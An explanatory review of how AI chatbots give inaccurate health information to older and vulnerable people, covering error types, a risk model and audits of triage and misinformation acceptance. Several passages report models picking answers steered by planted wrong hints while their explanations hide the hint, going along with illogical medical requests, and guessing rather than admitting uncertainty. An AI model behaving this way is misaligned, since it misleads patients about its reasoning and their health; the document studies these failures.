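# Inaccurate health information in AI-generated text for older and vulnerable people

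## Kinds of error, and why some readers are more exposed

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to write fluent replies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs. People use them to ask about symptoms and medicines, to put hospital letters into plain words, and to summarise data from a watch or home sensor. Search engines now place LLM-written summaries above their results, so many people read such text without having chosen to. About a third of US adults reported using AI for health information or advice as of March 2026 (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*). Older people can benefit a good deal from having a patient explanation available at any hour. But some of the text is wrong, and an error about a dose matters more to people who take many medicines.

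### Tailored letters before chatbots

Computer-written health text is older than LLMs. In the 1990s several research groups built programs that produced personalised letters and booklets for patients, often with the mail-merge technique that puts a name into a form letter. *Tailored Patient Information* (Reiter and Osman, 1997) discusses two such systems from Aberdeen. GRASSIC produced asthma booklets that mentioned only the reader's own medicines and their side effects. Patients with severe asthma who received them had half as many hospital admissions as those given standard booklets, but GRASSIC never went into routine use. The other system, still at an early stage, wrote letters encouraging smokers to quit.

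Reiter and Osman thought it probably inevitable that such documents would sometimes contain mistakes, whether from wrong entries in a patient's record or from software bugs. They considered it acceptable for bad tailoring to make a smoking letter slightly less persuasive, as long as the letters worked overall. Medically harmful advice was a serious problem for which they had no ideal remedy. A doctor or nurse could read each document first, as happened with GRASSIC, but this takes staff time and may be impossible when a program writes on demand. Disclaimers, such as a warning about dairy allergy in a recipe, weaken the personalisation that justifies the system. A letter could give facts and stories rather than instructions, unless its purpose is to explain a treatment. People could also accept some mistakes and ask only that computers make fewer than doctors do. Reiter and Osman thought this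 unlikely at the time, because one patient made ill by a computer might be enough to end a system's use.

With mail merge, people write the sentences in advance, and a clinician can read them all. An LLM composes new sentences for every reader, so it can make mistakes even when the record is correct and the software has no bug.

### Why fluent text can be false

In pretraining, the long first stage of its training, an LLM learns to match the patterns in a very large body of text. Given a question, it produces a likely continuation. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the model is trained to produce plausible continuations rather than true ones. When the model lacks the answer, the most likely continuation is still a confident-looking sentence. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for fluent output that is false or has no support in the source.

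Cleaner training text would not cure this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. They compared writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Anyone can turn a language model into a sorter by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. Mistakes in sorting then imply mistakes in writing:

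$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_sort is the sorter's error rate. The fraction compares the number of valid statements with the number of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model can be expected to give false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays. It is plausibly also prone to errors about drug interactions that few people have written about.

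Later training could teach a model to produce "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a right answer and none for that response, so tuning a model to score well rewards guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that human feedback can have the same effect, since raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. The paper also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

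The wording of an AI answer gives readers little indication of whether it is right. Kaliappan, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of LLMs for Supporting Older Adults*, warned that true and false statements appear equally confident. Later measurements mostly support this. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge such as "probably". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging carries some information, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. When a question lacked something needed to answer it, only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned what was missing. This is worrying for health questions, because people often leave out important details.

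### Five kinds of error

"Hallucination" is too narrow a term for errors in health text because it doesn't cover missing warnings or true statements that mislead. Five other terms are more useful.

A *factual error* contradicts established medical knowledge. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) gives an example from a summary written for a patient: "We diagnosed a seizure, and you can continue driving your car". *MedFact* (2025) also counts wrong reference ranges for laboratory tests as factual errors. A correct statement can become a factual error when guidance changes. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) distinguishes answers that keep the outdated advice from answers that blend old and new. Blended answers may be harder to spot because some of their content is current.

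*Inconsistency* means that a text contradicts itself, or that the same question gets different advice when it is repeated or reworded. Someone who has missed a blood-pressure tablet might read "take it now" on Monday and "skip it" on Tuesday, with no sign of which is right. Rewording a question seems to cause more inconsistency than repeating it exactly. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of LLM-written patient information and found generally good consistency when researchers repeated the same question. For *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked Google's AI Overview and the search tool Perplexity why a given procedure was safe, and then why it was dangerous. The two answers drew on largely different web pages,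 so a frightened patient and a hopeful one could read different evidence about the same hysterectomy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between pages averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity.

A *mismatch with user-provided information* contradicts, ignores or invents details about the reader. In another example from *A Data-Centric Approach*, a summary gives an aspirin dose of 81 mg where the hospital notes list 300 mg. Both are ordinary doses, so a pharmacist without the notes would see nothing odd. *CuraView* (2026), a system for checking clinical documents against a patient's record, lists further forms, including a reversed negative ("no chest pain" becoming "chest pain") and an invented fact that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The reader is often best placed to catch a mismatch, if they remember the true detail.

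Researchers measure faithfulness and factuality separately because the two can differ. *Faithfulness* is the share of statements that the model's source supports, and *factuality* is the share that outside medical evidence supports. For example, a summary that copies a wrong dose from a medical record is faithful to the record but factually wrong.

An *omission* is a missing warning or fact that makes otherwise correct text unsafe. For example, advice to take ibuprofen for a sore knee is reasonable for many adults, but without the relevant warnings it is dangerous for some people who have kidney disease or take blood thinners. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) similarly looks for anything whose absence makes an answer harmful or inconsistent with the medical literature. According to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), omissions accounted for more than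 80% of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tested AI advice on cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Omissions are also hard to notice because the text that is there is correct.

*Misleading but accurate text* consists of true sentences that together give a false picture. Wong and colleagues searched for 13 diagnoses that most doctors regard as disputed. Both search tools always mentioned the dispute when the query was the name alone, but only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did so when the query asked for the symptoms. Asked about the complications of 28 procedures, the tools gave technically accurate lists, but just 4% and 5% of answers included any figure for how rare the complications were. Such a list could lead a patient to refuse a useful biopsy. Text about a person's own day can mislead in the same way. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (Li,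 Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an older woman whose sensor-based summaries correctly recorded her movements around the kitchen and made her look housebound, although she went out to walk her dog.

The categories overlap. Leaving out that a diagnosis is disputed, for example, is an omission that also makes accurate text misleading. Researchers must also decide which errors to count. *MedVAL* (2025) instructed physicians to mark an error only if it affected clinical understanding, decisions or safety, a threshold close to Reiter and Osman's. Two studies with different thresholds will report different error rates for the same text.

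### From error to harm

A wrong sentence injures nobody by itself. The reader has to miss the error and act on it, and the act has to cause an injury. The risk can be written as a product:

$$R = P(E)\times P(U\mid E)\times P(A\mid E,U)\times P(I\mid E,U,A)\times S$$

*E* stands for an error in the text, *U* for the reader not noticing it, *A* for the reader acting on it and *I* for an injury. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier events. *S* is the severity of the injury. Safety engineers use the same form for medical devices. *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* reports that ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for such devices, defines risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. *A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety* splits the likelihood into the probability of a hazardous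 situation and the probability that it leads to harm.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one answer in ten contains an error, half of readers miss it, a fifth of those act on it, and one in twenty of those who act is injured. The chance of injury per answer is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. Halving any of the four probabilities halves the risk, so getting more readers to check answers can in principle do as much good as improving the model. A person who read one answer every day for a year would have about a 17% chance of injury, if the days were independent.

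Error tolerance is a reader's willingness to keep using a system after noticing mistakes they judge to be minor. It could make a later, more serious mistake easier to miss. It could also contribute to over-reliance, which means acting on wrong output that the reader could have checked or rejected.

| Part of the product | Question | Evidence that informs it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Is the text wrong? | Audits of answers; checks of personalised text against the reader's details |
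| Unnoticed | Does the reader miss it? | Experiments with known errors; studies in homes |
| Action | Does the reader act on it? | Experiments that record decisions; surveys of use |
| Injury | Does the act cause harm? | Case reports; research on injuries from medicines |
| Severity | How bad is the harm? | Clinical judgement, usually on a graded scale |

Evidence about injury is the thinnest. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a clinician's advice is recorded in a chart and a harmful drug generates an adverse-event report, while a conversation with a chatbot is normally visible only to the company that runs it. Researchers therefore rely on expert grading instead, which the device standard permits where exact probabilities are unavailable, according to *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*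 (2026) uses two seven-point scales. Advice to stop a prescribed medicine immediately scores 7 for likelihood of harm, and death or permanent disability scores 7 for severity. Such grades are useful for ranking dangers, but they are not probabilities, so harm that scores 6 for likelihood need not be twice as likely as harm that scores 3.

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) tested voice assistants that predate LLM chatbots. They gave 54 adults problems about medicines and emergencies to put to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. The participants then reported what they would do, and a doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that could follow. Participants settled on an action in 168 of 394 tasks. Of those actions, 49 (29%) could have caused harm, including 27 (16%) that could have caused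 death. Alexa failed in 92% of its tasks, so it rarely gave participants anything to act on, and it led to only two potentially harmful actions. Siri, which participants liked and trusted most, led to 27 potentially harmful actions.

Bickmore and colleagues examined 44 of the harmful cases and blamed the assistant alone in 13, the user alone in 20 and both in 11. In the most common pattern, the participant left out part of the problem and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. An audit that compared the answer with the question would have found no error. The participants had an average age of 42 and nearly all had adequate health literacy, so the study cannot show how frail or cognitively impaired people would have fared.

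### Who is more exposed

*Multidimensional Factors and Predictors of Vulnerability and Frailty in Older Adults* defines vulnerability as a changing state with biological, psychological, economic and environmental causes. Frailty is a narrower term for a decline across the body's systems that leaves a person less able to withstand stress. The causes of vulnerability matter at different points between reading inaccurate health information and being harmed by it.

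Medicines and kidney function mainly affect whether acting on wrong information causes injury. Each additional medicine adds another possible interaction. *Polypharmacy, drug–drug interactions, and potentially inappropriate medications among older adults* studied 236 older patients at one Ethiopian hospital, of whom 34% took five or more medicines and 47% had at least one potential interaction. Kidney filtration falls with age, as *Evaluation of Beers Criteria Implementation in the Community Pharmacy Setting* describes, so standard doses of drugs cleared by the kidneys can build up in the body. The Beers Criteria, a US list of medicines that older people should generally avoid, therefore have separate tables for interactions and for reduced kidney function. Taking medicines on the list is associated with hospital admission and death, according to *Community Health Empowerment Through Clinical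 Pharmacy*, though people who take them may be sicker to begin with. In a Korean study of hospital records, *Adverse drug events leading to emergency department visits*, chronic kidney disease was among the conditions associated with drug-related emergencies. None of this research involved AI-written text, but it shows how a dose that is correct for most adults can be too high for a reader with reduced kidney function.

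Cognitive impairment makes errors harder to notice. It can weaken memory for where a claim came from and strengthen reliance on claims that feel familiar, as *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* explains. A reader might then remember a chatbot's earlier mistake without remembering its source. Anil and colleagues list asking a full question and following it up as a condition for getting a useful answer, and cognitive difficulties can make both harder.

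Health literacy, the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information, also affects whether readers notice errors. People with less of it believe more false health claims, according to the studies that Alabri (2026) reviews in *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*. In one of those studies, though, people who rated their own online health skills highly were worse at telling AI-written health misinformation from the human-written kind. Alabri also cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which exposure to misinformation had only a small average effect on false belief (a standardised difference of 0.28). Many readers therefore resist false claims, but the small average could include a few who do not. Anil and colleagues found that LLM answers often required a university reading level, which adds to the difficulty.

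DeVerna and colleagues report that AI answers in languages other than English are substantially less accurate and less consistent. A person who switches to English for better answers may have more trouble understanding them. People with poor access to care are also less able to check an answer with a professional before acting on it, and for some, a chatbot may be the only affordable source of medical advice. *Barriers and facilitators of health information seeking behavior among older adults* found that older adults frequently rely on relatives and health professionals for information. An older person with neither has nobody to ask before changing a dose.

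Age alone is a poor proxy for a reader's vulnerability. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Ageing and health* (2025) states that there is no typical older person and that some 80-year-olds have capacities similar to those of many 30-year-olds. *Does Chronological Age Adequately Stratify Perioperative Risk?* found that being 70 or over was a poor predictor of a long hospital stay in a group of surgical patients. After the researchers accounted for frailty and physical function, age was not independently associated with length of stay, but frailty still was.

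Older people are not generally more gullible. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 US experiments in which 11,561 people aged 18 to 88 judged news headlines. Older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and more inclined to call any headline false. However, judging headlines is very different from judging a personal answer about one's own tablets, and such experiments probably include few people with dementia. In contrast, *One Dose Is Not Enough* cites a finding that people over 65 were seven times as likely as those aged 18 to 29 to share false political news, but people can share a story without considering whether it is true.

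Age is still a rough guide to risk, because reduced kidney function and long medicine lists become more common with it. *Machine learning-based prediction model for emergency department visits using prescription information* reports that, among Americans who went to an emergency department because of a medicine, 48.9% of those aged 75 and over needed admission, compared with 38.6% overall. But a healthy, sceptical 80-year-old may be at less risk from a chatbot's mistake than a 55-year-old with kidney failure and no doctor. Studies of chatbots therefore need to record participants' medicines, kidney function, memory, literacy, language and access to care, as well as their age.

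## Audits of chatbot answers

An audit estimates the chance that a chatbot's answer contains an error, which is one factor in the overall risk. Researchers write a fixed list of questions, put them to one or more chatbots and save the answers. Experts then grade each answer against criteria chosen in advance, and the researchers report the share that fails. An audit can cover hundreds of answers at little cost because no patients take part, but only experiments with people can show whether readers would notice the errors.

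The result depends on which questions the researchers choose. In everyday use, the error rate is a weighted average over every kind of question that people ask:

$$P(E)=\sum_q w_q \times P(E\mid q)$$

Here *w_q* is the share of everyday questions that are of kind *q*, and *P(E|q)* is the chance of an error in answers to that kind. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gets half of all questions about disputed treatments wrong and a tenth of all other questions. An audit that asked only about disputed treatments would find an error rate of 50%. If one in ten everyday questions is about such treatments, the everyday error rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 14%.

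### Questions that invite misinformation

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok for a study in *BMJ Open*. They asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), for a total of 250 answers. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly steer a lay reader towards an ineffective treatment, or towards harm if the reader followed it without professional guidance. Two experts in each subject graded the answers. They judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic, as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports.

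Tiller and colleagues designed their audit as a stress test, choosing subjects in which misinformation is common and wording the questions to draw it out. Newswav's *We are AI experts. Here are the dangers of using chatbots* lists some of the questions. One was "Which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer?" A good answer has to reject this question because it assumes such therapies exist. Another was whether there is a proven stem cell therapy for Parkinson's disease, which an older person might well ask sincerely. Open-ended questions, which usually called for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

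The experts graded accuracy and completeness together, and also looked for false balance, which means giving unsupported claims the same standing as established evidence. The 49.6% therefore includes incomplete and misleading answers as well as false ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* describes an answer from Grok that made the benefits of covid vaccines seem open to debate. The chatbots gave few caveats and declined to answer only two of the 250 questions. Their references had a median completeness of 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list, so readers would often have been unable to use the references to check an answer.

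Tiller and colleagues acknowledged that their adversarial approach may have overstated how common bad answers are, and companies have updated many of the models since February 2025. The 49.6% figure is the rate at which early-2025 chatbots failed on questions chosen to be hard, so it can't serve as *P(E)* for an ordinary question today. It is an even weaker guide to the risk for a frail person who takes many medicines, because the five subjects did not include drug interactions or doses.

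### The sources behind an answer

Many chatbots now attach web links to their answers, and these links can expose readers to claims that the answers avoid. A team led by Jeremy Snyder asked six chatbots whether stem cells could treat Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries, set in five cities, and sorted the 5,025 links returned. Research institutions accounted for 49.1% of the links, businesses selling treatments for 23.4%, and government and other public institutions for 3.7%, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026).

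Snyder reported that many of the stem cell businesses made unsupported claims about treating Alzheimer's disease. But the 23.4% covers all three conditions, and the share for Alzheimer's alone could be quite different. For instance, 17.3% of the for-profit links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that is unrelated to dementia. The researchers suspect that these clinics wrote about stem cells only to appear in more searches.

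Counting links also does not measure errors, because an answer can correctly state that stem cells do not cure Alzheimer's disease and still cite a clinic that sells them. The danger is that a worried spouse follows the link, perhaps taking it as a recommendation.

For-profit providers made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. Yet Grok had the highest share of problematic answers in the *BMJ Open* audit, at 58%. The two studies probably tested different versions, but their contrasting results are a good reason not to choose a "safe" chatbot based on one audit.

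Chatbots can also pass on fabricated research. In 2024 a team invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and put fake studies of it online, one of which stated that the whole paper was made up. Within weeks, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, chatbots were presenting the condition as real to people who described their symptoms.

Restricting a chatbot to official pages would exclude clinics' pages and hoaxes, but its answers would depend on what officials publish. The White House launched America.gov in September 2026 and promised that its answers would come only from government sources. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Gounder (2026) asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported both right and wrong answers. Its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary,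 who has publicly questioned whether vaccines prevent infection. An answer that accurately reflects an agency's page will repeat any errors on it. One physician's 37 questions can reveal such errors, but they are too few, and too concentrated on contested subjects, to estimate how often an older user would encounter them.

### False claims in the text a reader supplies

People also give chatbots their own documents, such as hospital letters, and ask what they mean. In *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a document contains a mistake. They ran 20 models on more than 3.4 million prompts built from three kinds of text: real discharge notes into which two physicians had inserted one false recommendation, 140 pieces of health misinformation from online forums, and short invented cases. The basic prompt asked the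 model to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. The researchers counted a claim as accepted when the model failed to flag it.

The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, almost 47% of those in discharge notes and 9% of those from Reddit, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that one altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe it, and that several models treated this as ordinary guidance. The formal style of a hospital note seems to have made false advice harder for the models to detect, which is a concern for older patients because they probably have more such notes than most people.

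The 47% figure applies only to notes that already contain a false recommendation, as every altered note in the test did. Most real letters presumably contain none, so people are far less likely to encounter a repeated error this way. However, the prompt told the models to look for mistakes, and they might miss more when someone asks only for a summary in plain words.

Acceptance also depended on the wording around the claim. It fell to roughly one in eight when the prompt included an argument that the claim was popular. It rose with an appeal to authority, such as a statement that a senior clinician endorsed the advice. A patient's message saying "my consultant told me to do this" might have a similar effect, although the researchers tested the words of a supposed clinician.

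Larger models generally did better. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) accepted more than 45% of claims on average, while those above 30 billion typically accepted fewer than 25%. According to an editorial reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the least susceptible, and models tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. A tool labelled as medical is therefore not necessarily safer. The best performer was already an older model when the study appeared, so current models may well accept fewer claims.

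### Advice on how urgently to seek care

Wrongly advising someone to wait for care can be fatal. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, then tested its triage, meaning its advice on how soon a person needs care. They wrote 60 cases from 21 specialties, and three physicians agreed on the correct urgency of each. The team ran every case in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance, which gave 960 answers. ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well but understated the urgency in more than half of its answers about true emergencies, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

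When a version of a case included somebody playing down the symptoms, ChatGPT's advice shifted strongly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7), according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). If 5% of answers would otherwise not have been urgent enough, an odds ratio of that size would raise the figure to about 38%. An older person who puts breathlessness down to age may be giving a chatbot the same kind of cue.

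The 51.6% rate for emergencies made headlines, but it is based on very few cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the released data and found that only four of the 60 cases had the emergency department as their sole accepted answer. Two described worsening asthma and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Each case was presented in 16 versions, giving 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 advised less urgent care than the case required, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. Because the 64 answers cover only four cases, they provide much less information than answers about 64 different emergencies would.

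The test also differed from ordinary use in that ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now), and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, separately varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer. When a model answered in free text, two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each converted its advice into a letter.

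| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 cases | Too little urgency, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence score | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The rate for emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%, although the medical facts never changed. The 50% is weaker support for the headline than it looks. All of the answers behind it received a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but they typically advised being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department at once if a blood sugar reading was high or the patient could not take one. Many clinicians would find that advice reasonable. The physician who reviewed two of these answers rated both as safe.

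The letter format could also make models look worse. In a separate asthma case, three of the models chose the right letter in at most 24% of runs but recommended emergency care in every free-text answer.

These results make the 51.6% figure a less reliable estimate, but they do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product, and the model generated a new answer for each format, so some of the variation may come from the advice as well as its scoring. In every format, most answers treated one asthma case, described by symptoms alone, as less urgent than an emergency. The reviewing physician disagreed with the answer key on this case because the patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, so part of the measured error is a disagreement between doctors.

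Another Mount Sinai finding, which does not depend on the letters, is that ChatGPT Health's alerts pointing to a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk conversations than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

About 60% of the free-text answers made urgent care conditional on information the model had not been given, such as a glucose reading or whether tightness in the chest returned within four hours. A clinician on the telephone would set similar conditions and then wait for the patient's reply. The plan works only if the patient can carry it out, and someone with dementia who lives alone may not take the reading, or may not remember four hours later why they took it.

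### The same question in other words

The triage cases also test consistency. Rewriting them in a patient's style and allowing free text lowered the average score by only about three points, from 81.8% to 78.7%. But the effect varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 losing 9.2 points and GPT-5.4 gaining slightly.

Missing information reduced the quality of the models' advice more than informal wording did. In free text, the models gave acceptable advice in 84.7% of the cases with measurements such as vital signs or laboratory results, and in 72.6% of those with only symptoms and history. A study in *JAMA Network Open* that The Philadelphia Inquirer describes found a much larger gap. Researchers gave 21 models 29 cases based on a medical reference book, releasing the details in stages. The models got the diagnosis wrong about 80% of the time when they had little information, and performed well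 once they had fuller information. In the voice-assistant experiment by Bickmore and colleagues, participants often left out part of the problem, so the information in the early stage may be closer to what an ordinary user provides.

A wrong suggestion in the question can be worse than missing information. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the researchers added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", ChatGPT chose that answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' almost never did. Explanations that left out the hint would have looked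 to a reader like independent medical reasoning.

People often put their own theory into a question ("it's just my new tablets, isn't it?"), though most of what patients write is less forceful than an explicit hint on an exam, which a model might reasonably treat as reliable information from the person setting the task. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied a related weakness, the tendency to go along with illogical medical requests. The models initially complied with up to 100% of them. If a person has misremembered what a medicine is for, a model with this tendency may confirm the mistake.

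DeVerna and colleagues warn that chatbots' accuracy and consistency drop outside English, so an English-language audit gives a poor estimate of both for many migrants. Most of the audits in this section used English questions. Mount Sinai lists non-English use and the safety of medicines among the subjects for its future tests.

Audits need separate tests for misspellings, because some are trivial and others change the question. For example, hydralazine lowers blood pressure, while hydroxyzine is an antihistamine. If a person types a spelling between the two names, an answer about either drug could be wrong, so the safe reply is to ask what is printed on the box. A test that adds random typing errors to its questions could easily miss this problem, which is more likely to affect people with poor eyesight or unsteady hands.

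### Answers to family caregivers

When a person has dementia, the reader of a chatbot's answer is often a daughter, son or spouse. Goel, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RubRIX*, developed a checklist for such answers with the help of clinicians. It has 29 yes-or-no checks grouped under five risks:

- Inattention means failing to respond to distress or to a sign of danger.
- Bias and stigma covers demeaning language about patients or caregivers.
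- Information inaccuracy covers false, outdated or unsupported statements.
- Uncritical affirmation means endorsing a harmful belief or way of coping.
- Epistemic arrogance means sounding certain where nobody could be, such as declaring from one behaviour that dementia has reached a late stage.

The score is the share of checks that find a problem:

$$\text{RubRIX}=\frac{1}{29}\sum_{i=1}^{29}x_i$$

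where *x_i* is 1 if check *i* finds the risk and 0 if it does not. An answer with three problems scores 3/29, or about 0.10. Every check has the same weight, so a cold tone can count for as much as advice to stop a medicine suddenly. The score therefore can't stand in for the severity term in the risk product.

Goel and colleagues collected 10,321 posts from ALZConnected, an online community for dementia caregivers, and 10,017 from a general caregiver forum on Reddit. Six models answered the posts, and a seventh, GPT-5-nano, applied the checklist to the answers. On the dementia posts, answers from GPT-4o-mini failed about 1.3 checks on average, and those from MedAlpaca, a small model adapted for medicine, failed about 3.1. The posts are real questions from people under strain, so they are more realistic than the exam items and stress tests in other audits. However, people who post on such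 forums may be more distressed, or more used to computers, than caregivers in general.

Checking chatbot answers for false statements isn't enough, as one exchange shows. A caregiver asked about pain control for an elderly father with a back injury and mentioned that he had talked of killing himself. GPT-4o-mini's first answer supported doubling his pain medicine and described types of catheter, but didn't mention suicide. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4 told a family to move a father with dementia into care regardless of what he wanted, a judgement no model could safely make from one post.

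GPT-5-nano also suggested improvements to each answer, and the model that wrote the answer then revised it. GPT-4o-mini's revised answer about the father's back injury urged the caregiver to take the suicidal statement seriously and warned against doubling the dose. Across the six models, one revision cut the score by 51% to 97% on the dementia posts and by 25% to 98% on the general posts. The paper's summary gives a range of 45% to 98%, which leaves out the weakest results. A second revision usually added little.

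The near-total cuts overstate the improvement because the same model wrote the feedback and graded the revision, so the score partly measures how well an answer followed the checklist. Two clinicians compared 50 pairs of answers and found only modest, though consistent, improvements in tone and in attention to the caregiver's distress. They also found new errors, including a reference to a possibly nonexistent "sunshine list" for gaining privileges at a care facility. The human reviewers agreed with GPT-5-nano's judgements on roughly 90% of the answers they checked, which makes the scores useful for comparing models, but GPT-5-nano may have missed some dangers.

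### Newer models

Audits become outdated quickly. One of the more recent, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, asked each of four chatbots 11 questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers (18%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of these answers, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. The researchers judged none of the 44 answers potentially harmful.

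This is much better than the *BMJ Open* result, but the two rates are not comparable. A question about a wrist ligament is less contentious than one about alternatives to chemotherapy, and the graders applied different standards. The samples are also small. If a chatbot makes no errors in *n* independent answers, the highest true error rate compatible with that result at the usual 95% level is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

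This gives 24% for the 11 answers from ChatGPT 5.5 and about 7% for harmful advice across all 44 answers. None of the four chatbots typically met the study's target of a sixth-grade reading level, although ChatGPT 5.5 came closer than Copilot or Gemini.

Even high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, can change easily, as the effect of the wrong hints on exam answers showed. Changing the instructions can also raise a score. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician, GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable triage advice in 90.0% of cases without further training, the best result in their study. A benchmark score therefore applies to a model together with its instructions, and a company can change either without telling users.

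OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests, and developers report working specifically on health answers. Meta used training data curated with more than 1,000 physicians for its April 2026 update, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI has worked with more than 250 physicians to make its models better at recognising uncertainty and asking follow-up questions. These changes are reasons to expect fewer errors, but not measurements of the error rate.

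Omissions may make up a growing share of the remaining errors. They already accounted for most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study, and the wrist audit found no false statements from two of its four chatbots. But the wrist audit counted inaccurate and misleading statements, so an answer that only lacked a warning could have passed. The *BMJ Open* graders gave one grade for accuracy and completeness combined, so readers cannot compare the two kinds of error over time. To establish a shift towards omissions, researchers would need to give older and newer models the same questions, including some about people with several medicines and poor kidney function, and count false statements and missing warnings separately.

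## Tests of text written for one reader

Personalised text is written to fit one reader, using a profile, past questions, records or sensor data. Researchers who grade it have to check it against the reader's details as well as medical knowledge.

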